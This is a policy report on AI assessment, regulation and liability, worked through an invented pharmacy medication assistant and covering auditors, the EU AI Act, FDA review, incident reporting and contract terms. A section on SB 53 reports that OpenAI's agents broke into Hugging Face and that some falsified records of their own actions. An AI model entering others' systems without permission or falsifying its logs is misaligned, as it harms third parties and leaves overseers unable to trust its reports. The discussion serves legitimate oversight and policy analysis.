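Supporters of private assessors argue that governments lack the staff to test AI and can't write rules quickly enough. California's agency has until 2028 to set out how it will approve assessors, while a private firm could add a new test within days of discovering a new kind of failure. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market in which governments license private regulators and AI companies choose among them. Governments would set the goals and check whether the private regulators met them. Without those checks, the regulators could compete for clients by being lenient.

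Outside assessors may also notice things that a company's own staff miss. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that they could reduce conflicts of interest compared with internal reviews and bring a wider range of expertise. But it stresses that it is still very hard to design tests that measure what assessors want to know.

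A badly designed assessment scheme can make matters worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that assessments could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example too narrow in scope to change what employers do. That law may also have created false comfort. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports saying that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law only required them to publish some ratios.

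Companies can also influence the standards. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, and competition among their employers may stop any one company from writing the rules to suit itself. But all the companies would benefit from tests that are cheap and easy to pass, so the agency shouldn't treat their agreement as evidence that a standard is strict enough.

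Some of the pressure for these schemes comes from advocacy groups. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January version, names the bill's source as Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs. Firms that sell assessments will gain directly if laws or customers require them, and the companies that pay for them may prefer a private assessor to a government inspector. Outside assessment may still be a good idea, but these interests are a reason to ask for evidence that a scheme finds faults and gets companies to fix them.

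### Who checks the assessors

One way to check assessors is accreditation, in which a recognised body examines their competence and impartiality. This requires an agreed standard. One existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate under it could show that the invented provider has a procedure for investigating dangerous answers, but not how many dangerous answers the assistant gives. Desai describes a newer scheme from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

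In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, its term for outside assessment. It plans to start with the assessors, by developing a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills they need, which could later become the basis for professional certification. Starting there is sensible while technical standards are unsettled, but a voluntary code will do little to protect the independence of an assessor that fears losing its largest client.

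The United States has a body that oversees financial auditors, but AI still has no equivalent. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The board decides which firms may audit companies on the stock market, inspects their work and can fine them. In 2023 its inspectors concluded that in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US financial regulator had urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so.

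An equivalent body for AI could copy Gujarat's back-checks without assigning every assessor at random. If 100 providers each paid a $10,000 levy, the money would fund repeat tests of 20 of their products at $50,000 each, and no provider could choose who carried them out. The levy could rise with sales, since $10,000 may be too much for a small firm.

Such a body would also need to see the original reports. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for New York's audits and found that some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They recommend a central public repository with a standard format. Buyers could then see how often each assessor reports faults. If one assessor passed 98 of 100 medication assistants while the others passed about 80, it might be too lenient or it might have better clients, and the oversight body could find out which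 by repeating some of its tests.

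## What regulators can require before and after sale

An outside assessor can find that a product is dangerous, but usually only a regulator can keep it off the market. Before sale, a regulator can require the provider of the invented medication assistant to show that the assistant is safe enough to sell. After sale, the regulator can require the provider to look for harm, report it, and correct or withdraw the assistant. The European Union and the United States both have such requirements for medical devices, but many AI products are not medical devices.

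### Whether the assistant is a medical device

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the law's Annex III list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit. Answering customers' questions about medicines is not on the list. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

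The answer for the assistant therefore depends on EU medical device law, particularly on the assistant's intended purpose, which the provider states in its labels, instructions and advertising. An assistant that only finds the right passage in an approved leaflet would probably not be a medical device. One that recommends a painkiller to a customer with kidney disease probably would be, because it uses facts about that person to guide treatment.

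Device law sorts software by how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about treatment is normally class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible damage. From class IIa upwards, the provider needs a notified body, which is an assessor that a national authority has designated.

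| Version of the invented assistant | Likely status under the AI Act | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Finds passages in approved leaflets | Not high-risk | Nobody |
| Advises individual customers on treatment | High-risk, as a medical device | A notified body |
| Helps an insurer set the price of customers' health insurance | High-risk, through Annex III | The provider itself |

As the last row shows, some high-risk systems get no outside assessment. Providers assess nearly all Annex III systems themselves. The exception is biometric systems, such as some facial recognition, which need assessment by a notified body unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards.

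These rules give the provider a reason to understate what its assistant does. If it markets its treatment adviser as a tool for finding leaflets, it may avoid assessment by the notified body. Regulators can look at the advertising as well as the label, but customers will ask the assistant about their own illnesses however it is described.

### Conformity assessment step by step

If the provider accepts that its assistant is a class IIa device, it must complete a conformity assessment before sale to show that the product meets legal requirements.

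The provider starts with risk management, listing the ways the assistant could hurt people when they use it as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. The list should include harm to customers who don't mention their kidney disease. The provider reduces each risk, for instance by making the assistant ask about kidney disease, and tests the result against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand. It then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

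The provider records this work in a technical file, along with the assistant's design, its data, its test results, the arrangements for human oversight, and a plan for monitoring it after sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets small firms complete the file on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design changes and complaints.

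The notified body examines the file and the procedures. Under the AI Act, it can ask for the training and test data and run its own tests. If other methods fail, it can also ask for access to the model and its parameters. The provider would need the model developer's help to give that access, and the Act requires the two companies to arrange this help in writing.

If the assistant passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the assistant's compliance, and adds the CE mark, which allows the assistant to be sold throughout the EU.

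The provider chooses and pays its notified body, which creates the same pressure towards leniency as in other private audits. Device law limits this somewhat. A provider can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. A notified body that learns of an earlier refusal will presumably look harder at the reasons for it.

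### The missing standards and the new dates

This procedure sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

The standards and many of the national authorities that should enforce the law are behind schedule. The omnibus gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

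The Commission had proposed to start the rules only after confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available, or by a set deadline at the latest. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules may now begin before the standards are ready. If they do, each notified body would have to decide for itself what accuracy is appropriate for advice about painkillers, and one might accept an error rate that another rejects.

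The provider also can't yet be sure which duties it will have. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the overlapping duties. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the rules for products begin.

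A provider that launches before the deadline can also keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change. This rewards providers for leaving a design alone, even when a change would make it safer. The invented assistant may not benefit for long, because the developer will eventually retire the language model and force a change. Medical device law applies to the assistant in the meantime.

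### FDA review and updates approved in advance

In the United States, the FDA itself usually decides whether a medical device can be sold. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective. The 510(k) route is quicker, but a device that matches an older one may share its faults.

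Some software is exempt from review because it only advises health professionals and lets them check the basis for its recommendations. The hypothetical assistant advises customers, so it would not qualify. As in Europe, it might fall outside device law if it gave only general information.

Review before sale puts the burden of proof on the company. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the AI industry, examined the FDA's approval of drugs as a possible model for AI. It found that the FDA has the most influence before sale, when a company can't earn anything from a drug until it supplies the evidence. The agency's powers are weaker once people are using the drug. The institute also points out that an AI system, unlike a drug, may change after approval.

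The FDA can approve planned changes to a device along with the device itself, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit power to do this in December 2022. In the plan, the company describes the changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the company follows the plan, it doesn't need a new review for each update.

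The provider of the invented assistant might propose to add new leaflets and brand names every month. It would ask each updated version 3,000 fresh questions and release it only if pharmacists found no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers would then be 1 in 1,000.

The plan would also need to cover what happens after a failed test. A version that gives dangerous answers to 1 question in 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of passing. If the provider could run the test ten times without fixing anything, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40 percent. The plan could prevent this by requiring the provider to find and fix the cause of the failure before retesting.

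The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after sale. Substantial modifications require a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Both approaches work best for changes that the provider can foresee and control. A provider would struggle to write a useful plan for a language model that its developer has not yet built, so switching to a new model would probably require a new review.

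### Finding and reporting harm after sale

Once the assistant is on sale, the AI Act requires its provider to collect and analyse information about how it performs, following a monitoring plan that the provider draws up. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the omnibus kept the requirement for a plan but dropped the compulsory template. The Commission must publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The pharmacy chain's weekly reviews of conversations could supply much of the information, if its contract lets it share the results with the provider.

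Serious cases must go to a public authority, but laws differ on what counts as serious.

| Law | What the company must report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for widespread breaches or serious infrastructure disruption |
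| EU medical device law | Incidents that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a serious public health threat |
| FDA rules for device makers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days | 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | 15 days | 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
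| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents" at large developers of such models | 72 hours | |

If the assistant is a medical device, its provider must report injuries under device law, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. Device law also covers near misses, which fall outside the AI Act because its definition of a reportable incident requires actual harm.

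Suppose the assistant gives 10 dangerous answers a week, every customer follows the advice, and 1 in 100 of them is seriously injured. That makes 520 dangerous answers and about five serious injuries a year. If doctors trace only one injury in five back to the assistant, a rule that covers only known injuries would produce about one report a year. A rule that also covers near misses could produce hundreds, if someone is checking the answers. Regulators would see the pattern much sooner, but they would need staff to read the reports.

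When a provider in the EU learns that its high-risk system breaks the rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. National authorities can also order it to do so. For some products, the omnibus gives this power to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which can also inspect a company's premises and fine it. The AI Office mainly covers products whose maker also trained the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large platforms or search engines. It would not cover the assistant, because different companies made the model and the product. National authorities also remain responsible for medical devices.

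Software is easier to withdraw than a drug because the provider could switch the assistant off for every customer within minutes. But that wouldn't help a customer who followed its advice yesterday and is still taking the wrong tablets. To warn her, the pharmacy chain would need a record of what the assistant told each customer.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

California said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

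SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and most of them require someone to get hurt.

| Kind of incident | Why the break-in did not clearly qualify |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters, causing death or injury | Nobody was physically hurt |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | The law defines such a risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
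| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Nobody was physically hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified records of their own actions, but someone would have to show that this raised the risk of a catastrophe |

The last kind comes closest to covering the break-in. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test was about cybersecurity, so that exclusion would not clearly have applied. A regulator could therefore have argued that the break-in was reportable, but the developer judges first, and the wording is loose enough that it could easily decide otherwise.

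Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. A California State Assembly analysis lists, among the changes to the bill, limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. This spares companies from reporting, and officials from reviewing, every unexpected behavior in a test. But it also excludes the cases regulators could learn most from, because an agent that breaks into one company without hurting anyone may do more damage next time.

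New York seems unlikely to fill the gap, even if its reporting deadline is shorter. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 covered some incidents without injuries, such as a model acting on its own, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. But in December, CalMatters (2025) cited a report that New York would substantially rewrite the law, largely to match California's language.

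OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The fact that tougher rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors is not a reason to reject them. One modest change would require companies to report any case in which a model enters another organisation's computers without permission, even if no one is hurt. This requirement would be easier to apply than a test of catastrophic risk.

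Even then, the public might learn little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and it keeps details of security weaknesses from attackers. But a pharmacy chain couldn't look up whether its provider's model had been involved in an incident.

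### Whether the rules fit the harm

Many people who propose AI regulations choose a tool, such as a licence, before asking which harm it would prevent. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined four such tools and found that each could fail to achieve its purpose.

| Tool | Difficulties that Guha and colleagues identify | How these might affect the invented assistant |
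|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some information may be impossible to collect, and agencies need experts to verify the rest | Nobody can list every question the assistant would answer badly |
| Registration | The criteria for registering may not track risk | A register of the largest models would include the developer's model but not the provider's faulty filter |
| Licensing | It is hard to set standards that hold for every use, and licences may protect established companies | A licensed language model could still give bad advice about painkillers |
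| Auditing | Uniform criteria are hard to find, auditors may lack independence, and good audits are expensive | A small provider might not be able to afford one |

Guha and colleagues' main example of a poor fit concerns biological weapons. A 2023 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had given students without scientific training pointers towards causing a pandemic, and some people responded by proposing licences for language models or limits on open ones. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may work better. Models have improved enormously since then, so the comparison with Wikipedia is weak evidence about the danger today. Those controls would still be useful, though, because they apply wherever someone gets the instructions.

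The goals of regulation can also conflict. The hypothetical assistant would be safer if it referred more questions to a pharmacist, but customers would then get fewer answers at night. Reviewing real conversations helps find errors but exposes customers' health problems to more people. If a law requires safety, usefulness and privacy without saying how to balance them, someone else has to decide how much of each to give up.

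Sometimes a rule about something other than AI would do more good. Guha and colleagues argue that reforming other regulations may meet some of the demands for AI regulation. For example, requiring pharmacies to have a pharmacist on call at night would help the customer with the blood thinner whether or not she uses an assistant.

These are good arguments against choosing a tool before identifying the harm, but weaker ones against rules for particular products. The AI Now Institute accepts that a general-purpose model is hard to evaluate for safety when nobody knows all its uses. It points out that the FDA also regulates suppliers of drug ingredients but concentrates on the final product, whose safety and effectiveness are easier to check. Pharmacists can agree on which answers about blood thinners are dangerous even if nobody can define a safe language model. The model developer would still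 need to document its model well enough for the provider to test the product.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, also want regulators to concentrate on results. They argue that explanations of how a model reached its answer can be unreliable and can make people trust a bad answer, so the law should require validation both before and after deployment. They propose publicly funded test data and computing power to help small firms, such as the invented provider, with the cost. They leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

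Another reply is that governments need some regulation to find out what else to regulate. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 on these grounds in *Trust but Verify*. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for certainty, serious harm may come first. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which officials can check and use to write better laws.

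This is a sensible start, but the checking is weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs stronger evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. The Hugging Face break-in provided the kind of evidence the law was meant to produce, but the break-in became public through other means.

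### Regulators' staff and independence

Officials can't verify a company's claims without people who understand the technology and are free to report what they find. The main US government centre for testing advanced AI, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), now has trouble with both.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The whole budget would pay for at most ten of the Level 2 audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend for leading AI companies, at $1 million or more each.

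The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since been acting director. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

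Both could happen, and a larger budget would not remove the critics' worry. If the centre published its methods and results on a fixed schedule, outsiders could at least notice when a report was missing. Because the centre has stopped publishing, nobody outside can compare what it found with what the government said, so its independence is harder to judge.

Regulation is still worth pursuing despite staff shortages, since a legislature can pay for more staff or make companies pay. Under the omnibus, the AI Office can recover the full cost of supervising and investigating a company when it finds a breach, and providers pay for assessments by notified bodies. But the AI Office has to hire experts before it can find any breaches. The omnibus requires that it receive "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget.

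## Which company in the supply chain is best placed to prevent a failure

Regulators will miss some failures, so safety also depends on who pays when an AI product causes harm. Three companies supply the hypothetical medication assistant, and each could prevent some of its dangerous answers. A company that never pays for the harm those answers cause has little financial reason to prevent them, even if it could do so cheaply.

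### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. This is known as the problem of many hands. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make it worse, because groups produce software and often include parts that others wrote. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, lists three other barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified: bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

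Ethics Unwrapped applies these ideas to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer relied on software alone for safety checks that an earlier model had also made with hardware. Operators were used to dismissing the machine's frequent, cryptic error messages. Either the manufacturer or the operators could have prevented some of the overdoses, so each could blame the other.

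Separate companies often handle different stages of an AI supply chain. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) explain that a company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but may know nothing about the rest. They call this limit the accountability horizon. Because of this limit, neither the model developer nor the provider can judge alone how the hypothetical assistant will handle kidney disease.

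Even the assistant's written instructions may come from several companies. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a supply chain can add its own hidden instructions to a model but cannot see what the others have added. If the developer tells the model to avoid unnecessary questions, and the provider tells it to ask about other illnesses when they matter, the model might skip the question about kidney disease, although both instructions were reasonable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that risks of this kind may not appear until someone uses the product. It also suggests that companies may keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons.

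When many people work on a system, a single company can make clear who is responsible for what by giving them specific jobs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has model developers assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Nobody has the authority to assign these jobs across a whole supply chain, so contracts and liability law have to allocate responsibility instead.

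### Finding the cheapest way to prevent harm

In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that when any of several parties could have prevented an accident, the loss should fall on the one that could have done so at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important on the theory of accident law in fifty years.

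Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explain that the law has to decide who bears the loss because bargaining is costly. If it were free, the people at risk could agree with the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost, that it should do so. But customers of a pharmacy chain can't all negotiate with a model developer before they ask about a painkiller. Putting the loss on the cheapest cost avoider gives it a reason to act without any negotiation.

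Suppose the invented assistant gives 10 dangerous answers in 200,000 conversations each week, and 1 in 50 of those answers causes $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is 10 × 1/50 × $100,000 = $20,000 a week, or $1.04 million a year.

Users could check every answer against a leaflet. At two minutes each, this would take about 6,700 hours a week. If their time is worth $15 an hour, checking would cost about $100,000 a week and prevent at most $20,000 of harm. The provider could instead build a filter that costs $300,000 a year and prevents 80 percent of the harm.

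The pharmacy chain holds customers' prescription records, so it could also have pharmacists check the riskiest answers before customers see them. Suppose the records let it pick out the riskiest 1 percent of conversations, which contain 8 of the 10 dangerous answers. Pharmacists paid $60 an hour spend two minutes on each of these 2,000 answers and catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones. The developer could also retrain its model. Suppose this costs $3 million a year and works as well as the filter.

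| Who acts, and how | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users check every answer | $5.2 million | At most $1.04 million | Loss of at least $4.2 million |
| Provider adds a filter | $300,000 | $832,000 | $532,000 |
| Pharmacy chain has pharmacists check 1 percent of answers | $208,000 | $749,000 | $541,000 |
| Model developer retrains the model | $3 million | $832,000 | Loss of about $2.2 million |

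On these figures, users and the developer are clearly the wrong parties to act, while the provider and the chain are almost tied. It would be wasteful for both to act, because once the filter is in place, only $208,000 of harm remains each year, which is exactly what the pharmacists' checks would cost.

### When the answer changes

Which company is best placed to prevent a failure depends heavily on how many people use the product. If the provider's only customer were a small chain with 2,000 conversations a week, the expected harm would be about $10,400 a year, so a $300,000 filter would not be worth its cost. A pharmacist could check the riskiest 20 answers a week for about $2,100 a year. But if the provider sold its assistant to ten large chains, one $300,000 filter could prevent $8.3 million of harm, while ten teams of pharmacists would cost about $2.1 million.

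The developer is best placed to prevent a failure when many firms have the same problem. Suppose 50 providers sell similar medication assistants built on its model. Filters for all 50 would cost $15 million a year, or $300,000 each, but the developer could achieve the same reduction in harm for $3 million. After that, each filter would prevent only about $166,000 of the remaining harm and would no longer be worth buying.

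Users are best placed to prevent a failure when they have information that nobody else can get cheaply. For example, the assistant could ask customers with questions about painkillers whether they have kidney disease. If one question in ten is about painkillers and each answer takes five seconds, answering would take about $22,000 worth of customers' time a year. This would be worthwhile if it prevented even 3 percent of the harm. The provider still has to make the assistant ask, but only the customer can give a truthful answer.

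Real companies and courts rarely have figures like these. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) offered a simpler test, in which a court asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The court doesn't have to work out the best precaution itself. For the assistant, this party is often the provider, which sees the questions and answers and can change the filter.

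Sometimes more than one party needs to act. A filter may catch dangerous doses but miss an illness that appears only in the chain's records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in prevention. Dividing the loss then makes more sense than putting all of it on one company.

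### How contracts move the loss

AI companies often display a notice telling users to check important information. If every customer of the invented assistant did so, the checking would take $100,000 of work a week and prevent $20,000 of harm. If they all ignored the notice, it would prevent nothing, but the company could still cite it after an injury.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. All six made users responsible and liable for the output, particularly if someone else complained, but none promised accuracy or explained how users could control what the model wrote. The researchers argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, so courts might not enforce all of them.

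Tools for programmers have similar terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents covering nine AI coding tools. Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid, whichever was greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains required users to cover certain losses that they caused the company. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they had switched off or ignored relevant safety features. That exception is sensible because it gives customers a reason to keep an easy precaution in place.

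Business customers can negotiate, but the usual terms still favor sellers. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. In its sample, 88 percent of AI sellers capped their own liability, and 38 percent capped the customer's. Only 17 percent guaranteed that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42 percent for online business software in general. Sellers argue that AI is too unpredictable for firm guarantees. That is a fair reason not to promise that every answer will be right, but it doesn't rule out promising an error rate.

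Liability caps can remove the reason to prevent harm. Common Paper, a contract platform, reports that 96 percent of its online software agreements cap most claims at the fees paid. Suppose the pharmacy chain pays the provider $400,000 a year under a contract with such a cap. Without a filter, the assistant causes about $1.04 million of harm, of which the provider pays $400,000. With the filter, the provider pays for all of the remaining $208,000. The filter saves the provider only $192,000, so the provider won't spend $300,000 on it.

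The chain could solve this by paying for part of the filter. Without the filter, the chain bears the other $640,000 of harm. If it offered the provider an extra $150,000 a year to install the filter, both companies would be better off. But if the chain expects its own terms to pass that loss to customers, neither company has a financial reason to buy the filter.

The provider is also unlikely to get such a deal from the company whose model it rents. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a small customer depends on a large AI company far more than the company depends on it, so the company can refuse to change its standard contract.

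Losses also stay with users when nobody traces the injury to the product. If only one injury in five leads to a claim, the provider can expect to pay about $208,000 a year even without a liability cap. The filter would reduce that by $166,000, again less than the filter costs. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe a standard remedy of multiplying the damages in successful claims by the inverse of the share of victims who recover damages, in this case by five. But a court would have difficulty estimating how many injuries nobody noticed.

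### Whether people catch AI errors

Companies often present human review as the last safeguard. In the table, pharmacists caught 90 percent of the dangerous answers they saw, but that figure may be too optimistic.

People tend to go along with a wrong suggestion from a computer, even in their own field. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 percent and about 46 percent.

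Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. The chain's pharmacists would be looking for 8 dangerous answers among 2,000, or 1 in 250.

Both experiments used images, and pharmacists may do better with text about medicines. But if they caught only 70 percent of the dangerous answers, the net benefit of their checks would fall from $541,000 to about $374,000, and the provider's filter would be clearly better. A product that makes fewer mistakes could also make its reviewers less alert to the ones that remain.

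The chain could measure how well its pharmacists catch errors by planting some, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans. If it added 20 known dangerous answers to each week's reviews and pharmacists caught 14, it would know that its safeguard was weak. It could also have pharmacists write down their own advice before they see the assistant's, though each review would then take longer than two minutes.

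Requiring human review does not guarantee that the review works. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people were often unable to do what the policies required.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who misses an error may also take the blame for it. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the technology is protected at the expense of the nearest human operator.

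In the invented example, the blame would fall on the pharmacist who approved a dangerous answer after a two-minute check, because the pharmacist's name is on the approval. Yet the provider may have written a faulty filter, and the pharmacy chain may have given the pharmacist 250 answers to review in a shift. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same mismatch in AI agents, where the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability instead of whoever designed the faulty memory or document search behind it.

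Reviewers can also go uncredited for the mistakes they catch. AIhub, a website about AI research, points out that people in this position continually correct a system's mistakes, which makes the system look more reliable than it is. If the pharmacy chain counts only the errors that reach customers, it will miss the ones its pharmacists catch and might decide it needs fewer pharmacists. It should record the assistant's error rate both before and after review.

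Blame can also move to the user or the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases involving generative AI. About 36 percent of those included in the analysis assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

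A juror might first assign 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 percent to the company that deployed the AI, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. If the company is responsible for its product, the AI's 15 percent should go to the company, raising the company's share to 55 percent. One participant who had started with these figures did that, but another gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 percent and the user 45 percent. In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user.

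Some of that shift is arithmetic, because removing the AI leaves 15 points to divide and many people raised everyone's share. After the researchers allowed for this, blame still moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases. Users sometimes deserved it, as in a scenario where someone had used AI to clone a voice and fake a kidnapping. The experiment used short written cases and no deliberation, so real juries might behave differently, but it suggests that blame placed on "the AI" can end up falling on the person it hurt.

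### When users and deployers should pay

Users should still bear some losses. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that victims who always receive full compensation have no financial reason to take care. This matters more for lost money or damaged files than for serious injury, which customers have other reasons to avoid. If the assistant clearly asks about kidney disease and a customer gives a false answer to save time, no company could easily have prevented the result.

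Banks make a similar argument about AI agents. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The customer chose the agent, and the bank may not know that it is using the account. But the customer can't inspect the agent, so its provider may be better placed than the customer or the bank to prevent a wrong payment.

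Developers of general-purpose models cannot foresee every use. If the law made them pay for every bad answer about medicines, they might ban medical uses or charge every customer more, including those who never use the model for medicine. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI companies could ask customers how they intend to use a service, as banks ask about the purpose of an account. Once the provider has told the developer about its medication assistant, the developer has less excuse for withholding what it knows about the model's medical errors.

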